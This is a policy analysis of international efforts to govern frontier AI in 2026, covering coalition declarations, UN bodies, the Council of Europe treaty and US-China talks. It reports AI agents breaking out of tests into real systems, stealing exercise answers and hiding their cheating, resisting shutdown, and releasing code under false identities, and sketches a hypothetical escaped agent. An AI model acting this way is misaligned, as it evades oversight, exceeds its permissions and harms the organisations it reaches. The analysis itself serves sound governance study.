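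The leaders cited AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They insisted that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They then made three requests, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

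- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
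- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is oddly worded, because the leaders addressed it to companies when only a government can make a test mandatory. They did not promise to legislate. The second request covers the signatories themselves, but it sets no deadline and does not define a serious incident.

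The third is the most ambitious because it revives the idea of government thresholds, which had produced no results after Seoul. It would also give states a reason to meet before a disaster. But the leaders did not propose any thresholds or say what states should do once they met. They asked others only to "explore" an institution, which a government could do by holding a seminar.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was among the original signatories. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the powers that had not signed. Most of the companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, so almost all the signatories were asking for rules that would mainly bind companies in other countries.

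The call also disappointed some of the people who most wanted control. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed that week's calls for action at the UN but wanted every country to act at once. His proposals included licences before a company develops or releases a system, liability for companies, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to bar companies from their markets for failing to meet basic safety requirements. A national parliament could adopt most of this without waiting for a UN institution.

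### The Paris call

France had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, but on 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a longer text. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents the meeting as a follow-up to his lunch with AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian. The participants included eight foreign leaders, the US Treasury Secretary, the UN, the OECD and the heads of seven AI companies.

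It is not quite clear who signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All of them except France had also joined the Call for Control. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also left out the Japanese firm Sakana AI, one of the ten companies on Canada's list. The three additional governments may have signed late, since the declaration was open to new endorsements. Or someone may have confused attending with signing, since the nine are exactly the governments that attended Macron's meeting.

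The declaration has three parts. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control". The signatories say the network of institutes could help make test methods and results easier to compare. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

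The second part deals with responsibility. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. Policymakers recognise that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. The developers make several promises of their own:

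- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work towards clear internal governance, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which edits out its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they make no specific promise to prevent it. They want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, depend on such models. The shutdown promise does not cover copies running on other people's computers, because the developer cannot switch them off.

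The third part is about warnings. The signatories commit to sharing information, and they see value in classifying incidents the same way and reporting serious "AI control incidents" quickly. They recognise only the value of "exploring whether" a mechanism for doing this would help. Governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

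According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. On that point it is weaker than the Seoul agreement, in which many of the same companies each promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them. In Paris, the developers promised to have a way of shutting a model down but did not commit to using it at any particular point. The promise is still useful because it covers training and internal use, which many older safety rules, written with release in mind, do not.

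### A declaration without the two leading powers

On the five elements, the Paris call does better than the Hiroshima code in some respects. Its rules on shutdown and whistleblowers are fairly concrete but, like the code, it does not define which models it covers.

Verification depends on national authorities and independent evaluators, and no government gets a right to check what is happening in another country. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the urgent priorities, but Canada's version omits it from the same sentence. A breach has no consequences beyond those already in national law.

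The hardest question about these declarations is whom they bind. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc. In September President Trump had told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. At the end of that month, American AI companies signed what Euronews called a "moral" accord at the White House to police themselves (*Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle*, 2026).

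Washington is absent from the Paris call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, so it still reaches some of the most important developers. This helps, but companies can easily sign many such pledges. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in December, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which followed a meeting with King Charles III. Google could therefore endorse responsible AI there while declining the shutdown promise elsewhere. Such promises can also weaken when competition gets tougher, as the Seoul-era policies did.

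A stronger answer is market access, because American developers want to keep selling in the EU, Canada and Australia. If those governments turned the Call for Control's testing requirement into law, companies would have to comply to sell there, regardless of what Washington had signed. That could do a good deal to prevent misuse of models on sale, but it would do less to prevent loss of control before release. This kind of pressure can also be used against governments, as it was against America's allies with the access order in June.

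Signatures from the United States and China would not be enough either. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, which contained governments' clearest warning of catastrophe, and the New Delhi declaration, which contained no such warning, but neither text required them to limit anything. In their 2026 declarations, the coalitions ask for more, but they have not won the support of either country. Without the two powers, the coalitions can still prepare by agreeing on test methods, warning one another of incidents and having a draft ready in case a serious accident changes minds in Washington or Beijing. These preparations are worth making, though they would not stop a dangerous training run in either country.

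Some of the signatories are already looking for a broader forum. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China, unlike the two coalitions.

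## The United Nations and the Council of Europe treaty

Unlike the coalitions of 2026, the United Nations includes both the United States and China. Since 2024 its General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, and in September 2026 the Security Council discussed the danger of losing control of AI agents. None of this has limited what anyone may build. The Council of Europe produced the first treaty specifically about AI, which deals mainly with human rights.

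### Two resolutions and a compact

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution that encouraged governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. Both are recommendations that passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses.

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration that also deals with internet access, data and online safety. Its main promise on AI was to create two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments then negotiated the details and consulted outside groups (Onmanorama, 2026), and the Assembly established the Panel in August 2025.

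### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to Rudaw, Bengio chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

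The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review existing research and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), their work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". They may therefore report that a safeguard fails in tests, but they may not recommend a law requiring a better one. They have no right to enter a company, test its unreleased models or see its records.

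The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. Under its rules, the two co-chairs issue a summary instead of a negotiated declaration, so the Geneva session of July 2026 could not create new duties for governments. The co-chairs are also supposed to seek non-binding "common understandings" on priorities before the UN reviews the Compact in 2027.

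Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military side, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, but it means that if an army lost control of an AI agent, the incident would fall outside the Panel's remit, even if companies used the same underlying model.

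Governments discuss military AI in other parts of the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on it, over the objections of Russia and North Korea. In Geneva, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons. The Security Council can consider both military and civilian AI.

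### The Panel's first findings

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the Geneva session. According to Rudaw, the experts found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and wrote that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee matters if companies are giving agents more freedom on the assumption that reliable controls exist. But few complex technologies come with a guarantee, and its absence is not evidence that control will fail.

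Besides loss of control, the report describes a dilemma for governments, which need good evidence to regulate AI even though AI changes faster than researchers can study it, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In the UN's announcement of the report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that AI mainly benefits places that already have the institutions, skills and data to use it.

The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. Better network security would contain such an agent for a while, but an agent that understands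 its safeguards might plan around them. The panel suggested that keeping AI safe may now concern the security of all countries, and not only how companies run themselves.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the whole approach. They argued that the Panel had turned corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability, which lawmakers have long used. They also questioned why the Panel had started with this incident, and criticised it as opaque.

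Their point about liability is good, since a company that has to pay for break-ins by its agents has a reason to secure its tests. But the two explanations may not compete. A badly secured test doesn't explain why the agents tried to hide their cheating, and Bengio himself blames the companies' choices. Liability also works best after limited damage, when there is a victim to compensate and a company that can pay. It would do little about an irreversible loss of control beyond encouraging caution beforehand.

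The Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes the common complaint that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and cannot keep up with AI. That is fair for negotiations among governments, but the Panel moved faster, publishing its brief about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

### The summer's incidents reach the Security Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. South Korea organised another in September 2025. On 31 December 2025, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, though not on behalf of the whole Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four acknowledged significant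 risks from irresponsible use of AI.

France held the UN Security Council's monthly rotating presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called a meeting for the 23rd because of the summer's incidents, according to *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Barrot also cited versions of Anthropic's Claude that were not supposed to have internet access but had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every case.

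Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The number of known cases was already growing. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident, in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June (Reuters, 2026, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*).

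Although none of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, they matter because they crossed organisational and national borders, and a government could learn about one from a foreign company long after it happened, or not at all.

### What the speakers asked for

Bengio addressed the Council, along with chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Their main requests appear in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

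- **Bengio** warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, Stanciuc reported.
- **Altman** wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. He told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.
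- **Amodei** proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents.
- **Delangue** suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. He worried most about powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries, and warned against letting fear and science fiction drive decisions.

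The four largely agreed on incident reporting but differed over who is responsible for the danger. Amodei told the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. Bengio replied to the companies' usual argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Licensing could stop a domestic rival from overtaking a company that slowed down, but stopping a foreign rival would take an international agreement.

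Delangue also said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted, Reuters reported. A rule that makes models refuse anything resembling hacking can therefore hinder people trying to stop an attack.

### Positions of the governments

Barrot wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, in cyber operations as well as in biology and chemistry. Liberia's ambassador argued more broadly at the meeting that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning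 from tech leaders* (2026).

The United States was willing to discuss AI but opposed international governance of it. Its representative, Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He also rejected the argument that rapid progress justified a pause. A year earlier he had told the Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. By September 2026 the American government had accepted that incidents could require a channel to Beijing, but it still opposed giving any international body authority over American companies.

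According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and insisted that humans must keep the final decision in military uses of AI. He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

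Fu devoted much of his speech to access, opposing exclusive technology "small circles" and pressure on countries to choose sides, and encouraging open-source AI. At another Council debate on 24 November, he again objected to technological barriers and to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). These phrases presumably refer to American export controls. China's support for governance through the UN therefore doesn't mean it would accept a limit on its own frontier models, and Fu did not offer one.

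Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Its representative accepted only consensus-based dialogue among governments, which would leave out the companies that had just briefed the Council.

The meeting was a briefing and does not seem to have produced a resolution or any other agreed text, but a month later Barrot described it as the first step in an irreversible effort to regulate AI. The meeting put the issue on the Council's record and made the companies' chiefs answer publicly for their agents. Any second step depends largely on the permanent members.

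### What the Council could impose

The Security Council can use its binding powers to order economic sanctions, authorise force or require other measures. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. An abstention doesn't count as a veto, and the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting.

Most binding resolutions deal with a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, works more like a law for the whole world. It followed the exposure of a Pakistani scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The existing treaties mainly bound states, and governments feared that terrorists could exploit the gaps. The resolution gives every state three main duties:

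1. It must not support non-state groups that try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to try to do so.
3. It must keep account of related materials, protect them physically, and police its borders and exports.

A committee of the Security Council collects reports from states and helps them find assistance, but it cannot inspect laboratories or punish governments. More than 180 states have submitted at least one report, though a report does not prove that a state's laws work. National controls on biological materials have tended to lag behind those on nuclear and chemical materials.

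Resolution 1540 already covers some uses of AI. It requires states to forbid terrorist groups from trying to make biological weapons, which includes attempts that use a chatbot. Amodei's narrow agreement would add little unless it also covered the models themselves. A new resolution could, for example, require every state to make developers protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, test those models before release and report serious incidents to the government.

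Such a resolution would apply to all 193 members at once, including countries to which a developer might otherwise move, without years of ratification. National governments would still enforce the rules, which might make the resolution easier for Washington to accept than an international inspectorate.

Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution on AI, but the history of Resolution 1540 suggests that their support would depend on whom it restrained. All five could support Resolution 1540 in 2004 because it mainly restrained others. They kept their own nuclear weapons and gained some protection from terrorists. A resolution to keep dangerous AI from terrorists could serve their interests in the same way. One that limited frontier development would directly restrict American and Chinese companies, which their governments regard as national assets.

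Even the narrower version would run into a dispute over open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can keep them from a particular group, so the resolution would have to stop the release of sufficiently dangerous models. But China presents openness as a benefit to poorer countries, and many American companies also depend on it.

Another problem is that governments have no agreed definition of a dangerous model, whereas Resolution 1540 could build on treaties and control lists that already identified dangerous materials. Some governments also objected in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for everyone else. That complaint would be louder over AI, because many developing countries already fear that safety rules will keep them from using the technology.

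Resolution 1540 is a much better precedent for controlling misuse of AI than for preventing loss of control. It targets groups acting outside the law, but a company could lose control of an agent while working lawfully, in its own data centre, with its government's approval. To address that risk, the Security Council would need to regulate developers that governments themselves favour.

### The Council of Europe convention

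States can also bind themselves by treaty without going through the Security Council. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

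The convention requires each party to make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, privacy, discrimination and the reliability of AI systems. They must provide a way for people whose rights are seriously violated to complain and obtain a remedy. They must also have a process for assessing and reducing risks. They must consider whether some uses require a moratorium or a ban, but the convention does not require them to ban any particular use.

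Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf have to follow these rules. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The most capable models come from private companies, and this choice makes it hard for one party to tell what another owes it. Supporters could reasonably reply that countries with different legal systems need some flexibility.

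Three exceptions narrow the treaty further. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

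The research exception matters most for loss of control, because the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 were in training or under test. Breaking into systems that hold personal data could interfere with people's privacy, so a party could argue that the convention covers such tests. But the convention was not written for this purpose, and a lab could answer that it had expected its agents to stay inside the test.

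The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025, over a year after it opened for signature. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it has no duty to carry out the convention's terms.

### The five elements applied

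| Element | UN Panel and Dialogue | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | None for developers; the experts report and governments talk | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Thing controlled | None; the subject is non-military AI | AI systems in general, with exceptions for security, defence and most research |
| Verification | None; the Panel relies on evidence that others produce | National oversight bodies, and each party's own reports to a conference of the parties |
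| Consequence of a breach | None | Remedies in national law; negotiation between the parties |
| Who is bound | Nobody, though all 193 UN members can take part | Only parties that ratify, once the treaty is in force |

On paper the convention has an answer to every question, which puts it well ahead of the UN process. Its rule covers how people are affected when governments and companies use AI. That can protect someone wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm, but it sets no limit on how capable or autonomous a model may become, so a country could comply fully and still host a dangerous training run.

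The UN process imposes no rules, so its value depends on whether it helps governments agree on facts. American and Chinese scientists both sit on the Panel, and demand for such a body has grown. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Incident reporting would be a sensible next task, since the Council's guests agreed on it and the General Assembly could ask the Panel for a common definition by majority vote, which no permanent member could veto. Companies would still be free not to report.

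## Agreements between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. These are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either may build. Older examples include hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and rules for how warships behave near each other.

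Confidence-building measures differ from arms limits, which cap or ban something, such as missile launchers. A country could keep every confidence-building promise it has made and still double its arsenal. These measures are comparatively easy to agree on because neither side gives up a weapon and there is little to inspect.

### A line for leaders and rules for captains

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow-Washington hotline because messages between them had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a tougher one arrived before they had replied. Khrushchev had his final message read on Radio Moscow to save time.

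In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum, with a technical annex, to set up a direct communications line. The documents specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader. The line, popularly known as the red telephone, carried text rather than speech because conversation through interpreters invites mistakes and hasty replies. Operators tested it every hour to find faults before a crisis.

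Neither government publishes a log of the hotline's use, so the record is incomplete. Its first known use in a crisis was in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which went ahead regardless. A hotline is useful mainly for correcting misunderstandings about a rival's intentions.

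The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 was for people much further down the chain of command. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been following each other at dangerously close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other's formations and signal what they are about to do. They must not aim guns or missile launchers at one another. Governments give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy or where it may sail.

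Serious incidents became less common after 1972, though not only because of the agreement, since relations were also improving at the time. The navies kept meeting through most of the 1980s, when relations were hostile. Even so, in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

### From Geneva to Washington

Fudan University traces the AI talks between the United States and China to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led for the United States, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

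In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. It was easy to accept because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and because it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance. It does not cover the systems that warn leaders of an attack, so a president could keep full control of the decision and still order a nuclear strike because an AI system had misread a radar signal.

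The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold new talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they named the talks and added a channel for incidents.

Each government published its own version. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

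| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
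| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to adopt "SI" too, but his government kept "AI". More importantly, the passages on AI contain no promise to test models, prevent loss of control or limit anything. A single conversation would satisfy a commitment to "exchange views". AI is one of eight outcomes on the Chinese list.

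Officials have described larger aims in speeches and briefings. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be valuable, but neither government included it in its September text.

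### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two best-known results come from American interviews.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither leader had named a specific guardrail, so it is hard to call this an agreement on guardrails.

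The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different rules. He wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, but he also described the agreement as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may have little control.

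In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. It doesn't contradict Bessent, and at the Security Council China had also wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses. But the military understanding still rests on an American official's remarks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

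### An unfinished hotline

Before the September summit, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The fact sheet that followed did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

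Neither government has published which office will respond on the channel or how quickly. By early December, neither seems to have announced that the channel was working or had been used. They also don't seem to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, so the leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange. By comparison, the negotiators of 1963 had settled the cable route and equipment before they signed.

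Getting China to answer is a problem, because it has left crisis calls unanswered before. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have argued that crisis channels make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, which they want to discourage. That objection is weaker for AI accidents, which neither government wants. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

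### The first hours of an incident

Suppose that an AI agent at an American company escapes from a test at 8 p.m. on a Friday in California and scrambles the cargo records of a Chinese port. It is 11 p.m. in Washington and noon on Saturday in Beijing. The port's cranes stop, and Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers. They cannot rule out an attack by the US government. The two governments would have to use the channel to settle at least five questions that day.

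1. **Does it count as an incident?** A stopped port might or might not affect national security. If officials must agree on that before they use the channel, they could lose the hours that matter. A rule to report doubtful cases too would produce false alarms but save time.
2. **Who calls first?** China can see the damage, but the United States is better placed to find the cause. Washington may not know that anything has happened, however. A duty to warn China would work only if American companies had to warn their own government.
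3. **Who picks up?** Bessent led the American side of the negotiations, but the Treasury does not run the response to cyberattacks on ports. In Beijing, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the police and the army could each have a claim.
4. **Why should China believe the answer?** "Our agent did it by itself" is also what a government would say to cover up a deliberate attack. The company's logs could support the claim, but they might reveal commercial secrets, and the OpenAI agents of 2026 tried to hide some of what they did.
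5. **Who stops the agent, and what happens meanwhile?** The company can shut down copies on its own machines. If the agent has copied itself to a Chinese server, a Chinese operator has to find it, probably with American technical help. Beijing would also have to decide how long to hold off retaliating.

The reverse case could be harder. If someone in another country ran a Chinese open-weight model that attacked an American hospital, the Chinese developer could not switch the model off, and Beijing might deny responsibility.

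During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order their forces to stop, but the American and Chinese presidents may be unable to stop an AI agent that has escaped human control. A working communication channel between the two governments would not prevent such an escape. It could still keep an accident from growing into a conflict between the two states and help engineers contain the agent sooner, and these benefits are enough to justify building one.

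### How each government sees catastrophic risk

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He argues that slowing down would help China catch up. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation of AI on the same day that he spoke of minimum guardrails. Bessent takes shared risks more seriously in public, but he too sees America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

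Xi regularly says that AI must stay under human control. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

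Each country's position suits its own interests. The United States is ahead and would lose most from a slowdown, while China is behind and would gain from one. That is a reason to treat China's warnings with caution. But Qiushi is written largely for the party's own officials, so the warnings should not be dismissed. Still, an essay is not a government commitment, and Beijing has not yet offered to limit its own models.

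### Chip controls and the Miami summit

The strictest limit between the two countries is the one the United States imposes on China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened this limit, including for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the most advanced chip China may buy, and only with a licence, according to AsiaOne.

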